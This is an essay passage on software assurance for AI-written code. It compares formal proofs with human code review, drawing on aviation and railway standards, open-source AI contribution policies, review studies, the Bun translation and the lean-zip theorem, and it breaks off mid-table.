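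DO-178C also requires independence for some objectives. At Levels A and B, someone other than the developer must verify that the source code complies with the low-level requirements. However, the standard's definition of independence allows a tool to do the equivalent of that person's work. A proof can therefore satisfy this objective without an independent human reader, provided the certification authority accepts the method and the tool.

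Under DO-333's conditions, the notation must have a precise mathematical meaning. The team must justify every assumption behind the analysis and the soundness of its method (that the method never accepts a false claim). It must also verify that it has translated the requirements into formal statements correctly. Kleppmann hopes for much the same division of labour.

Under DO-178C, teams may also use formal verification instead of certain forms of testing, as *Testing or Formal Verification* describes. AbsInt's *Relation to safety standards* likewise mentions complementing or replacing dynamic tests. Before DO-178C came out, Airbus used proofs on A380 software to replace some unit tests, which each run one small piece of a program by itself. But a team still has to run tests on the actual computer.

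DO-178C has no separate rule for AI-written code. It requires a team to qualify a tool, which means producing evidence that the tool is dependable, if the tool replaces or automates part of the process and nobody verifies its output. If an AI agent writes a function and a prover shows that the function meets its requirements, the team has verified the AI's output. The team may therefore not need to qualify the AI, but it has to qualify the prover because it is relying on the prover's result instead of a review.

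Aviation authorities have given more attention to AI as part of the aircraft than to AI that writes the aircraft's code. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning, for example, covers trained models that perform a task in an aviation product. An engineer with ordinary code from a coding agent would get little help from it and would have to start from DO-178C.

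### Paris line 14: proof instead of unit tests

The railway standards treat proof as one technique among several. EN 50128 listed techniques for each safety level in tables, and the newer EN 50716 keeps this approach. At the two highest levels, EN 50128 highly recommended formal proof, but the combinations of techniques it approved also included testing. A supplier could use a different combination if it justified the choice. Both standards require someone to verify the source code, and at the higher levels the verifier can't be the programmer.

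The best-known case of a supplier replacing tests with proofs is Matra Transport's control system for Line 14 of the Paris metro, which opened in October 1998 with driverless trains. Matra developed the system's safety-critical software with the B method. Engineers using this method begin with an abstract model of what the software must do. They then refine it in steps, adding detail each time and proving that the new version still agrees with the one before. The final version is concrete enough for a translator to turn into ordinary program code.

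The models came to about 115,000 lines of B, from which the translators produced 86,000 lines of Ada, and they generated 27,800 proof obligations. The prover handled most automatically, but about 8% needed a person to guide the proof, which took about seven person-months in total. Behm, Benoit, Faivre and colleagues reported the results in *Météor* (1999). The team did not unit-test the proved software, and nobody found a fault in it after the proofs, whether in functional tests, integration tests, trials on the line or service.

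That is an impressive record, though Behm and colleagues were describing their own company's product after less than a year of service. Lecomte, Servat and Pouzancre later reported in *Formal Methods in Safety-Critical Railway Systems* (2007) that the safety-critical software was still at version 1.0 and that no bug had been found. They worked for ClearSy, which sells the proof tool, but a fault in a driverless metro would have been hard to hide.

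Line 14 is good evidence that proofs can replace unit tests, but weaker evidence that nobody needs to understand the code. Engineers wrote the B models themselves, refined them step by step and guided more than 2,000 of the proofs by hand, so several people understood the reasons behind the Ada code by the time it appeared. If an AI agent had written both the models and the proofs, the same number of proof obligations could have been accepted without anyone at Matra being able to explain the design.

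Line 14 also had safeguards besides the proofs. Functional and integration tests continued, and a processor technique encoded data so that the system could detect hardware faults as it ran. A supplier that cites line 14 to an assessor should be prepared to show what it has in place of these safeguards.

### VIPER and the meaning of "proved"

Most of these rules allow or recommend proofs, but Britain's Ministry of Defence began requiring them in April 1991. Its Interim Defence Standard 00-55, which covered safety-critical software in defence equipment, called for a formal specification and formal arguments that the software met it. The standard also required static analysis and testing, so a contractor couldn't use a proof to avoid other checks.

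The standard distinguished formal proofs from rigorous arguments. A formal proof was a sequence of logical formulas, each of which was an axiom or followed from earlier ones. A rigorous argument was an outline of such a proof, allowed because complete proofs took skilled people so long. The standard made clear that the outline was not a substitute for a formal proof.

By then the Ministry had good reason to be careful with the word. During the 1980s, its Royal Signals and Radar Establishment had designed VIPER, a simple microprocessor for uses where a failure could kill people. The designers described it at several levels, from a specification of what each instruction should do down to the circuit of logic gates. To prove the chip correct, they had to show that each level agreed with the one above it.

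They began with proofs on paper. Avra Cohn, at the University of Cambridge, then used a proof assistant called HOL to check the upper part of the chain, completing the first link and part of the next. For the lowest levels, the establishment relied on simulation, running chosen sets of inputs through small blocks of the circuit. Publicity for VIPER nevertheless presented it as a commercial microprocessor with a proof that the chip met its specification.

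Cohn herself warned that a proof couldn't establish that the physical chip or the specification was correct. NASA then paid for an independent examination by Bishop Brock and Warren Hunt, who concluded in 1990 that no complete formal proof linked the top-level specification to the gates.

Charter Technologies, a small company that had bought rights to exploit VIPER, sold far less than it had hoped. In January 1991 it sued the Ministry, alleging among other things that the claims about proof had misrepresented the product. The Ministry contested the case. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who tells the story in *Mechanizing Proof* (2001), had predicted with colleagues some years earlier that a court would one day have to rule on what counts as a mathematical proof. The case nearly led to such a ruling, but Charter went into liquidation in June 1991, before it could be heard.

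Neither side's idea of proof was absurd. Some of VIPER's defenders replied that if only a complete formal derivation counted as proof, most of mathematics would be unproved. De Millo and colleagues had made a similar point about how mathematicians accept a theorem. Critics answered that a buyer who is told a machine has proved a chip correct expects a machine to have checked the whole chain of proof.

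The dispute was about what the evidence amounted to, not an accident caused by VIPER, but it's still a useful warning to anyone who signs a contract for proved software. "Formally verified" could describe every link from the specification to the machine code, or only the first. A contract should specify the levels the proof must connect, the property it must establish and the checker that must accept it. If the supplier may fill a gap with tests or an informal argument, the contract should specify which gap.

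The requirement for proof was hard to maintain. The Ministry issued a revised 00-55 in 1997 and later moved to a more general safety standard, 00-56, which required contractors to make a convincing case that a system was safe but gave them more freedom in how they did so. A contractor may still offer a proof, but no longer has to merely because the software is safety-critical.

### European law on products and AI

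The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't require anyone to read source code. Annex I requires manufacturers to carry out "effective and regular tests and reviews" of a product's security, but it doesn't specify whether a person or a tool does the reviewing. It doesn't mention proofs either. A manufacturer can include one in the technical documentation as evidence, but would still have to handle vulnerabilities found after the sale.

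Article 14 of the AI Act doesn't require anyone to read code before release, though it is easy to misapply here because it is about human oversight. It requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, which includes being able to understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it. An ordinary sorting function doesn't become an AI system because an AI wrote it, so Article 14 doesn't apply to it. If the proved program is part of a high-risk AI system, the provider must make that system open to oversight, but can do so without having anyone read the program.

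### Rules for code that an AI wrote

Open-source projects have dealt with AI authorship more directly than the safety standards have. In the Linux kernel, the person who submits a change must review all the AI-generated code in it and take full responsibility for it. An AI agent may not add the "Signed-off-by" line in which a contributor certifies the right to submit the code, because only a human can legally make that certification.

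The Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* require contributors to understand everything they submit and be able to defend it. One of the examples is a patch containing a chatbot-generated function to sort list entries. Even if the chatbot also proved the function correct, the submitter would have to be able to explain it. Maintainers, who decide what goes into each part of the kernel, can ask for extra testing, scrutinize generated code more closely or reject it outright.

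Linux kernel developers have argued more about how to label AI-generated code than about whether to read it. Brauner (2026), in *coding-assistants*, objected that naming the AI model gave proprietary software companies free advertising and gave reviewers little useful information. His patch reduced the label to "Assisted-by: LLM", and the current guidance on coding assistants has no label at all. The earlier guidance required review of all AI-generated code, and the current guidance still does.

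LLVM has a similar rule. It was still under discussion in January 2026, when Kleckner (2026) reported positive feedback from the project's council in *Strengthen our quality standards and connect AI contribution policy to it*. Contributors may use any tools they like, but they must read and review all AI-generated code before asking anyone else to look at it. LLVM always treats the contributor as the author, so contributors are checking their own work, and the independent review comes afterwards.

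LLVM's policy is especially relevant because one of its examples of a good contribution includes a proof from Alive2, a tool that checks whether a compiler optimization preserves the meaning of a program. LLVM calls the proof a strong signal of value and correctness, but it doesn't exempt proved changes from human reading. The only exception it lists is for a bot that helps maintain build files.

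LLVM's reason has more to do with reviewers' time than with bugs. The reviewers are volunteers, and the project doesn't want contributors to send them code that the contributors haven't read. A proof would reduce the effort of checking correctness, but maintainers must still decide whether the change is worth having and whether it fits the design. The policy is therefore good evidence of what a volunteer project needs, but it does little to show that running proved code unread is unsafe.

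Security bodies have mostly given advice. In a 2024 joint paper, the French and German cyber security agencies, ANSSI and BSI, recommended that developers check the code that AI assistants generate. The PCI Security Standards Council's principles for AI in payment systems are also guidance and don't change PCI DSS. Under these principles, AI may create, test and deploy software, but the process shouldn't be fully automated, and a human should be responsible for overseeing it. AI may also inform an approval decision but shouldn't give management-level approval itself, since it can't accept responsibility.

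A business could follow those principles without having anyone read the code. The responsible person might approve the release after looking at the theorem, the test results and the list of unproved parts. That would put a human in the loop in the council's sense, but it wouldn't meet the kernel's or LLVM's requirements. A policy that requires "a human in the loop" also needs to state what that person has to look at.

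Companies have their own rules, which outsiders often can't confirm. In March 2026, after several outages on Amazon's shopping site, the Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off AI-assisted changes. According to *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026), the newspaper attributed this to an email from Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the site's technology. The newspaper also reported that someone had deleted a reference to AI-assisted changes from a document before the meeting about the outages (Fortune, 2026).

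Amazon said the reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools were false. It said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, which had given an engineer inaccurate advice based on an outdated internal wiki, and that AI-written code caused none of them. The requirements are therefore unconfirmed and can't reliably be cited as an established industry practice.

NDTV, drawing on internal documents seen by Business Insider, separately reported a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 of Amazon's most critical systems, during which engineers had to get two reviews before deploying any change, regardless of who wrote it. This report and Amazon's denial could both be true, because a rule that covers every change is not a special requirement for AI-assisted ones. Unless Amazon made an exception, even a change that came with a proof would have needed the two reviews.

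## What human reading catches and what it misses

Neither a proof nor a reviewer catches every fault, so choosing between them requires knowing how well reviewers do in practice. Researchers have measured this since the 1970s, almost always on code that had no proof. A proof eliminates some faults before review, so reviewers of proved code will probably find fewer than these studies suggest.

### Inspections at Aetna

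In 1976 Michael Fagan of IBM described a strict form of code review called inspection. A team of about four people, including the designer, the programmer and a tester, studied the material separately and then met. One of them paraphrased the program aloud, covering every branch at least once, while the others looked for errors. A moderator wrote the errors down and later made sure someone had fixed them.

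Fagan's *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* reports results from the insurer Aetna, which tried inspections on a COBOL program of 4,439 statements. Inspections of the design and the code found 38 errors per thousand statements. Unit tests found another 8 per thousand, and nobody found any more during acceptance testing or six months of use. Inspections therefore caught 82% of the known errors.

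That figure comes from one small program by two programmers, and it can't include errors that nobody found. About half the errors the inspections found were logic errors, and in most of those something was missing rather than wrong. A proof might not have found these omissions, because whoever wrote the specification could have left out the same things.

Inspections were also slow. For systems software, Fagan suggested that each person prepare at about 125 lines an hour and that the team then go through the code at about 150. He found that teams became less effective after two hours and recommended no more than two such sessions a day.

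### How fast people can read

Most companies now use a lighter form of code review, without meetings. The best-known figures on its speed come from Cisco, where 50 developers reviewed every change to a teleconferencing product for ten months, ending in 2006. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* reports that the developers found far fewer defects per thousand lines when a review covered more than 200 lines. It recommends never reviewing more than 400 lines at once, going no faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour, and stopping after 60 to 90 minutes. It concludes that a reviewer who goes faster than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code at all. Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, put the best results at about 300 lines an hour or less.

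The analysts worked for SmartBear, which sold Cisco the review software. They had no count of the defects that reviewers missed. They treated finding few defects per thousand lines as a sign of poor reviewing, but some developers may have read quickly because the code was simple and had few defects. The limits are plausible and roughly agree with Fagan's, but they are rules of thumb.

Developers at Cisco sometimes added notes for their reviewers, and reviewers found hardly any defects in those changes. Either the developers had noticed their own mistakes while explaining the code, or the notes had stopped reviewers from thinking for themselves. SmartBear looked at 300 of these reviews and favoured the first explanation, since reviewers often argued with the notes. It would be risky to assume the same of an AI agent's notes, because an agent can fluently explain incorrect code, and a proof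 attached to the change could discourage reviewers from arguing.

### Security flaws and Heartbleed

Reviewers do worse at finding security flaws. In one experiment, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, and none found all seven. The more experienced developers weren't necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so some of their success may have come from reporting anything that looked suspicious.

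Reviewers often miss flaws they are able to recognize. In one experiment, many developers who had overlooked a common vulnerability found it once someone warned them it was there. Other researchers compared 516 Chromium OS reviews in which reviewers caught a security defect with 374 in which they missed one. Reviewers were more likely to catch the defect in longer reviews and less likely to catch it when the change was spread over many directories.

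Heartbleed was a simple fault that got past a reviewer. OpenSSL's heartbeat feature lets one computer check that another is still connected by sending it a short message to repeat. The sender also states the message's length. Robin Seggelmann, who wrote the feature, forgot to compare the stated length with the length of the message received. An attacker could send a tiny message, claim that it was 64 kilobytes long, and receive whatever was next to it in the server's memory, which might include passwords or private keys. Another OpenSSL developer reviewed the code and accepted it at the end of 2011. The bug became public in April 2014.

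The reviewer would have had to notice a missing line, which is harder than noticing an incorrect one. A proof that the code had no run-time errors wouldn't have depended on anyone noticing the omission.

But human reading also helped to uncover Heartbleed. Neel Mehta of Google found it while auditing OpenSSL line by line, at about the same time as the security firm Codenomicon found it with a testing tool. Mehta was searching for vulnerabilities, whereas the original reviewer was deciding whether to accept a new feature. That difference in purpose may explain more than skill does about why Mehta found the bug and the reviewer missed it.

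### What happened to review when AI wrote the code

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 developers at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of changes each engineer merged, and gave them a year to do it. The average active developer submitted 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company labelled about 90% of changes as AI-authored.

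The number of changes grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many changes per reviewer. People reviewed 68% of changes, down from 89%, and commented on about 21%, down from about 39%. Meanwhile, AI reviewed about 84%, up from about 19%.

Quality did not clearly decline. The company merged 85% of changes, down from 91%, and the share of changes that reverted earlier ones fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-authored change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature.

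The data can't show that the missing reviews had achieved little. Developers revert a change only after noticing a problem, so these figures leave out faults that stay hidden for months. The company may also have labelled safer changes as AI-authored more often. He et al. rule out only a sudden drop in quality, at a single company with unusually generous AI budgets.

Throughout the study, human reviewers approved about half of all changes without writing a comment. Some of those reviewers probably read the code carefully and found nothing wrong. Others may not have read it, and the records don't show which. A company that cites code review as a safeguard for its proved code should be able to show more evidence than a list of approvals.

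### How long it would take to read Bun

Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, had Claude translate its 535,496 lines of code, not counting comments, from the programming language Zig into Rust. About 64 copies of the model worked at once, and the translation took 11 days. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, says he merged it once it passed Bun's whole test suite, which makes over a million checks. The translation was not proved correct. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude.

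At 300 lines an hour, one person would need about 1,785 hours to read the 535,496 lines of old code. At Fagan's limit of four hours a day, that would take 89 weeks. The new code is longer, at about 780,000 lines, and would take 2,600 hours. To read it all in 11 working days at four hours a day, Bun would have needed about 60 reviewers.

Still, a company that needed someone to read every line could have had it done. Sumner estimates that translating Bun by hand would have taken three engineers a year, and 2,600 hours of reading is less than half that much work. The company would have saved work overall but lost most of the speed.

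It could also have read only part of the code. Rust's compiler enforces rules that prevent most memory errors, but programmers can mark blocks of code as "unsafe" to do things the compiler can't check. About 27,000 of Bun's lines are in such blocks. One person could read those in about 90 hours, plus the time to understand the code around them.

Sumner read much of the Rust next to the original Zig. For the rest, he relied on tests and AI reviewers. Two separate copies of Claude, instructed to assume the code was wrong, examined each change without seeing the reasoning of the copy that wrote it. They caught some serious faults, including one where the program freed memory that a library was still using.

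They also missed some. The translation introduced 19 known regressions, all since fixed. In one, a debugging check also added a file to a list the program needed. Zig runs such checks in every build, but the Rust version left this one out of release builds, so those builds never added the file. The two versions looked almost identical, so a reviewer comparing them could easily have missed the difference. A proof about the release build could have caught it if the specification covered the list.

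In another, Claude had set a size to 64 as a placeholder and written a comment saying the real value would come later. It never did, and some large projects ran into the resulting limit on filenames. A human reader who saw that comment would probably have asked about it. A proof would have exposed the low limit only if the specification required a higher one.

### AI reviewers and human reviewers

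AI can also find faults that people have missed for a long time. In January 2026, OpenSSL published fixes for twelve vulnerabilities, all found by the security company AISLE with its AI system. Some were more than twenty years old, even though programmers had examined OpenSSL much more closely after Heartbleed. AISLE has a commercial interest in the result, and the count of twelve doesn't include the vulnerabilities its system missed or the false alarms people had to sort through. But the findings are strong evidence that serious faults can remain in important code after years of human reading.

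Seeing an AI's review doesn't necessarily make a human reviewer better. Rosalia Tufano and colleagues had 29 experienced developers review programs, sometimes starting from a language model's review. Those who had the model's review concentrated on the places it mentioned. Compared with those who started without one, they found additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and they didn't save any time. A team that wants an independent human opinion should therefore ask for it before showing the reviewer what the AI found.

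People notice problems in AI-written code that automated checks miss. In August 2025 the research organization METR reported on an agent that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to attempt 18 tasks from open-source projects. The agent passed the projects' tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of the passing solutions was good enough to merge as is, because of problems such as missing tests, poor documentation and untidy code. A proof of correctness wouldn't have revealed most of these problems, since code can have them and still compute the right results. The model is now old, and newer ones may do much better.

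### People who understand the system

Reading code also teaches people how it works. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), Bacchelli and Bird studied code review at Microsoft by watching and interviewing 17 people, classifying 570 review comments, and surveying 165 managers and 873 programmers. Finding defects was the most common reason people gave for reviewing code, but only a small proportion of the comments concerned defects, and most of those were about small logic errors. Reviews also spread knowledge through the team, kept people aware of each other's work, and led to better solutions.

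Comment counts may understate the value of finding defects, since one serious bug can matter more than a hundred remarks about naming. Even so, a team that stops reviewing proved code also loses the other benefits of review, which the proof doesn't replace. If Naur was right that people can't change a program well without understanding it, the team will notice the loss when it next has to repair the code.

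There is some controlled evidence that programmers who rely on AI understand less. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin ran a randomized trial for Anthropic in which 52 mostly junior programmers used a Python library that was new to them. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, the skill they would need if the code failed. Participants who asked the AI to explain things did better than those who only had it write the code.

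The trial tested people right after a short exercise, so it can't show how well a team would repair a system it had run for years. He and colleagues also cite contrary evidence from a controlled experiment, in which developers had no more trouble extending code that others had written with AI help than code written without it.

These results are compatible because the second group had to read the code to extend it, whereas the programmers who did badly on the quiz had let the AI do the work they would have learned from. AI-written code may be understandable to anyone who studies it, but the danger is that nobody will study it until it fails and they have to understand it in a hurry.

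People can also understand a program without having reviewed it. Sumner argues that anyone who understood Bun in Zig will understand it in Rust, because Claude kept the same structure. That is reasonable for a close translation, though it will become less true as the team rewrites the code in more natural Rust. When an AI writes and proves a new program, the team has no earlier version to learn from. Someone would have to study the code, for instance by tracing a simulated fault through it before the program goes into use.

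### When a required reader can't do the job

A rule that requires a human reader could make matters worse if the reader can't do what the rule assumes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and found that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight these policies call for. He concluded that the policies legitimize faulty and controversial algorithms, because an agency can point to the human overseer instead of showing that the algorithm is fit for use. The overseer may also get the blame if something goes wrong.

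Green proposed requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public would then be able to review and approve the decision.

His argument applies quite well to a reviewer who silently approves twice as many changes as before. If a manufacturer states that "a qualified engineer reviewed all the code" in its infusion pump, a hospital will be reassured, but it shouldn't be if the engineer had only an afternoon to read 20,000 lines. The statement could even draw attention away from a weak specification.

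Johann Laux, a legal scholar, accepts that human overseers are unreliable. He argued in 2023 that institutions should therefore build distrust into oversight, with checks on the overseers themselves. Human oversight can then be worth having even though no single overseer is dependable.

Code review gives Laux's reply more support than many other kinds of oversight do. Much of Green's evidence concerned people deciding whether to follow an algorithm's advice about a particular case, where they may never learn whether they were right. Other people can usually confirm a fault in code, so a team can measure how well its reviewers find faults. It could plant ten known faults in a copy of the pump's software and count how many the reviewers find. If they find two, the team shouldn't present their approval as much of a safeguard. The test would also provide the kind of evidence Green wants.

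### Which faults each method finds

The studies and cases suggest the following division. The entries for proofs assume that the proof is valid and covers the code that runs.

| Kind of fault | Can a reader find it? | Can a proof find it? |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong result for a rare input | Often missed, because people can follow only a few cases | Yes, if the specification covers the result |
| A read past the end of a block of memory, as in Heartbleed | Sometimes, especially if the reader is looking for it | Yes, even if the proof covers only run-time errors |
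| Similar-looking code that behaves differently, as in Bun's debugging check | Easily missed | Yes, if the specification covers the behaviour |
| A requirement that nobody wrote down, such as a permission check | Yes, if the reader knows what the program is for | No |
| A placeholder that someone forgot to replace | Yes, especially if a comment mentions it | Only if it violates the specification |
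| Code that is correct but unnecessary, or hard to maintain | Yes | No |

A proof is therefore much better than human reading at finding faults that depend on following every case exactly, and rereading proved code for them is mostly a waste of time. Readers are more useful for finding what the specification left out, but they have to know to look for it. Some developers found a vulnerability only after a warning, which suggests that instructions make a difference. Reviewers of proved code should get a list of the properties that the proof establishes and be asked to look for anything else that could go wrong.

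## Checking what the theorem says

Reviewers who get a list of the properties a proof establishes will look for faults elsewhere. If the list includes a property the proof doesn't establish, nobody will check the code for it, so someone has to compare the list with the theorem.

The theorem is usually much shorter than the code or the proof. Pant (2026), in *Your Code Has Bugs. Lean4 Has Proofs*, reports 32,000 lines of proof for lean-zip, the AI-written Lean version of zlib, and a main theorem of about four lines. But even a short theorem can be easy to misread, so a reviewer should try to break it as well as read it.

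### Seven checks

1. Restate the theorem in plain words, after looking up the definition of every term in it. Somebody may have defined `is_sorted` so that it is true of every list.
2. List the inputs that the preconditions exclude, and find at least one that they allow. If no input satisfies the preconditions, the theorem holds for any program at all.
3. List the axioms, which are statements the proof relies on without proving them. If an axiom describes real code, run that code and look for an input that contradicts it.
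4. Try to write a wrong program that satisfies the theorem.
5. Confirm that a version of the program with a known fault fails.
6. Make small changes to the code, such as replacing < with ≤, and see whether the proof breaks.
7. List what the theorem leaves out. Ask at least about running time, memory use, secrecy and malformed input.

A theorem might state that an infusion pump never commands a rate above the prescribed one. A pump that never delivers any drug would satisfy it, so a reviewer who thinks of that case will ask for another theorem, or a test, about the lowest rate.

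An AI agent can do much of the work of inventing wrong programs and making small changes. A person still has to decide whether a program that passes is really wrong, since that depends on what the users want. Pant recommends validating the specification before an agent writes any code, when nobody is tempted to adjust it to fit a finished program.

### The main theorem of lean-zip

Let *d* be some data and *l* a compression level. The theorem is that

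decompress(compress(*d*, *l*)) = ok *d*

for every *d* smaller than 2³⁰ bytes (1 GiB) and every *l* from 0 to 255. In plain words, data under 1 GiB survives the round trip, and the decompressor reports success.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes decompression as "exactly the inverse" of compression, which is stronger than the theorem. Many different compressed files can hold the same data, so if you decompress a file and compress the result, you may get a different file. This would matter to a backup program that detected changes by comparing compressed files.

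The reviewer should also check which functions the theorem names, in this case `ZlibEncode.compress` and `ZlibDecode.decompressSingle`. In March 2026, kim-em's README for *lean-zip* described the library as Lean bindings to zlib, and its examples called `Zlib.compress`. Anyone who copied those examples would need to find out whether they were running the proved code or the original C library.

The precondition excludes data of 1 GiB or more. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, de Moura explains that the limit comes from the "fuel" used in the proof, a counter that caps how many steps a function may take. The library may handle a 4 GiB video correctly, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it, so a team with such files has to test the library on them or split them up. An empty file satisfies the precondition, so the theorem isn't true merely because no input qualifies.

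A Lean proof normally needs no axioms beyond three standard ones about logic. If the lean-zip proof also needed one about byte arrays, for example, the reviewer would have to test that axiom.

It is easy to write wrong programs that satisfy the theorem. Each of the following would pass.

| Wrong program | Consequence for users | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Both functions return their input unchanged | Files get no smaller | Measured sizes for typical files |
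| The compressor uses a private format | Other programs can't open the files | Files exchanged in both directions with ordinary zlib |
| The decompressor invents data when a file is damaged | A corrupted backup looks intact | Tests on damaged files, or a theorem that it rejects them |
| The compressor takes a week | The program appears to hang | Timings on large files |
| The decompressor lets a tiny hostile file expand until memory runs out | A server crashes | A limit on output size, with tests |

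The last problem is realistic. According to the README, streaming decompression had no built-in limit on output, so programs that handle untrusted files had to track the output size themselves.

A reviewer can take a known fault from the original library. *A Massively Spiffy Yet Delicately Unobtrusive Compression Library* lists zlib's recent security fixes, including one for a function that could write up to 8 MB past the end of a 32 KB buffer. The trigger involved a header with an invalid window size. Lean's checks should prevent that kind of memory error, but a Lean decompressor could mishandle the same header in another way. The theorem would still hold, because it covers only files that the compressor produced. Fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs, is a better check on malformed files.

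Small changes to the code can expose a different weakness in the theorem. Deflate, the compression method inside zlib, uses a table that assigns code numbers to lengths of repeated text. If the compressor and decompressor share that table, decompression could still recover the original data after two entries were swapped, even though no other program could read the compressed files correctly. A failed proof doesn't necessarily mean the changed program is wrong, because a step-by-step proof can fail after a harmless rewording of the code. A proof that survives a change that should have mattered is more informative.

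The theorem also doesn't cover secrecy. The CRIME attack of 2012 used changes in the size of compressed messages to recover secrets from encrypted web traffic. A compressor can return every byte correctly and still be unsafe to use on a message that mixes a password with text an attacker chose.

### Small files in the right format

Nobody can prove both that a compressor makes every file smaller and that its decompressor recovers every original. There are 2ⁿ messages of *n* bits but only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter ones, so at least two messages would have to share an output. Showing that a compressor is useful therefore requires measurements on typical files.

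A proof about the format is possible. Let E(*c*, *d*) mean that *c* is a valid Deflate encoding of *d*. A team could prove two statements:

- For every *d*, E(compress(*d*), *d*).
- Whenever E(*c*, *d*), decompress(*c*) = *d*.

The round-trip property follows from these. The functions that return their input unchanged would fail, because most data isn't a valid Deflate encoding of itself. The decompressor would also have to read valid files written by other programs.

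Someone still has to define E correctly. Senjak and Hofmann (2016), in *An implementation of Deflate in Coq*, found parts of the published standard unclear, so they wrote a formal version of it and a verified implementation. Senjak (2018) describes the formal standard as well tested and proves that a compressor is the inverse of the decompressor. *Unspecified edge cases in the DEFLATE standard* describes writing a decompressor from the standard alone and recording the cases the standard omitted. A theorem that a program "follows the format" therefore depends on the choices people made about those cases when they defined the format.

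There is evidence for lean-zip besides the round-trip theorem. According to *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the library's proofs also cover Deflate, Huffman coding and the CRC-32 checksum. A reviewer should check those theorems the same way. The library also passes zlib's existing tests. De Moura takes this to confirm that it behaves the same way as zlib, which is more than a finite set of tests can show. But a library that used a private format would fail any test that decodes a file from ordinary zlib.

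### How well people read specifications

People who explain lean-zip in plain words often change the meaning slightly. Pant describes the requirement as getting the original data back after compressing and decompressing it, and doesn't mention a size limit. CC (2026), in *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software*, quotes a related theorem about raw Deflate and describes it as covering every input under 1 GiB. The formula instead requires the data to be smaller than a maximum output size that the caller chooses.

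These are slips or simplifications in talks, and nobody was relying on them to approve software. Ho Chit Siu, Kevin Leahy and Makai Mann ran a more direct test in 2023. They asked 62 people, some familiar with formal methods, to judge whether specifications for a simple capture-the-flag game would keep a player safe and let it complete its task.

On average they were right 45% of the time. They were inclined to approve specifications, so they were less accurate on the faulty ones, and those who knew formal methods tended to be overconfident. The specifications used a logic about how events unfold over time, and a contract for a single function may be easier to read. Even so, a reviewer's signature is weak evidence that a specification is right if the reviewer has only read it. The reviewer should also supply the wrong programs they tried on it and the results.

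### Programs as specifications

If the specification is a simple reference program, reviewers can run it instead of reading some of it. AWS wrote such a program in Lean for Cedar, a language in which companies write rules about who may access what. The version that customers use is in Rust. If one rule permits a request and another forbids it, Cedar must refuse the request. A reviewer who isn't sure that the specification requires this can run the Lean program on an example.

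AWS also feeds random requests to both programs and compares their answers. Pant reports that AWS runs about 100 million such tests every night and ships no version until the programs agree. The tests don't prove that the Rust program is right for every request, but nobody has to work out the expected answers by hand.

A reference program also has disadvantages. It gives an answer in every case, including those its programmers never thought about. If a reference program for sorting customers puts two Smiths in a particular order, a faster program that has to match it must use the same order, even if nobody cares. The faster program must also reproduce any mistakes. The lean-zip project is developing a faster version and proving it equivalent to the readable one, so any mistake in the readable version's format would end up in both.

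### Specifications for 500 real issues

In *SWE-PROOF*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) applied most of the seven checks on a much larger scale. They started with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from 12 open-source Python projects, each with the developers' fix and tests. Most of the fixes are small, with a median of four lines added and two removed. For every issue, AI agents wrote a specification, a model of the fixed code and a proof that the model met the specification. They did this in three proof systems: Nagini, Velvet and Lean.

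In one issue, Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, cut off parts of some histograms because it calculated the chart's limits from a simplified set of points. The specification has two requirements:

- Every point (*x*, *y*) satisfies *x*min ≤ *x* ≤ *x*max and *y*min ≤ *y* ≤ *y*max.
- Each of the four limits equals the matching coordinate of some point.

Without the requirement that the limits touch the points, a program could choose enormous limits and shrink the histogram to a dot.

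The fixed code often calls functions that the fix didn't change. Proving all of those correct as well would have taken too much work, so the agents wrote axioms about them. For Matplotlib, the axiom is that a function for sampling points returns all of them in order when told to keep them all. The agents ran each real function on random and hand-picked inputs to look for violations, and used the prover to check that the axiom was strong enough to complete the proof. Nagini needed 264 axioms and Lean only 3, because Lean could usually define the unchanged function outright.

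For each specification, the prover then had to accept the fixed code and reject the faulty code, and it rejected all 1,709 faulty versions. It also had to reject at least 80% of the small changes to each program. Across these issues and a second, harder set, it rejected over 99% of about 25,000 changes. Ma and colleagues didn't require 100%, because some changes affect only what a specification rightly leaves open. They also compared the models with the real Python code on millions of inputs.

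Finally, other AI agents tried to write wrong programs that would pass. For an issue in Django, a framework for building websites, the task was to clear an object's identifier after deleting the object from the database. The agents wrote 20 programs, of which 19 reached the prover. The only one that passed was a correct solution written differently.

An earlier version of that specification had accepted two wrong programs. Both used database counts that the real code couldn't get without an extra query. The new version made those counts impossible to read, which ruled out any program that relied on them.

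### What a correct specification was worth

Ma and colleagues then gave the issues to Claude Opus 4.8. An issue counted as resolved if Claude's patch passed tests Claude hadn't seen.

| What Claude received | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| The issue and the code | 85.0% |
| The same plus a prover, with instructions to write its own specification | 83.8% to 85.6% |
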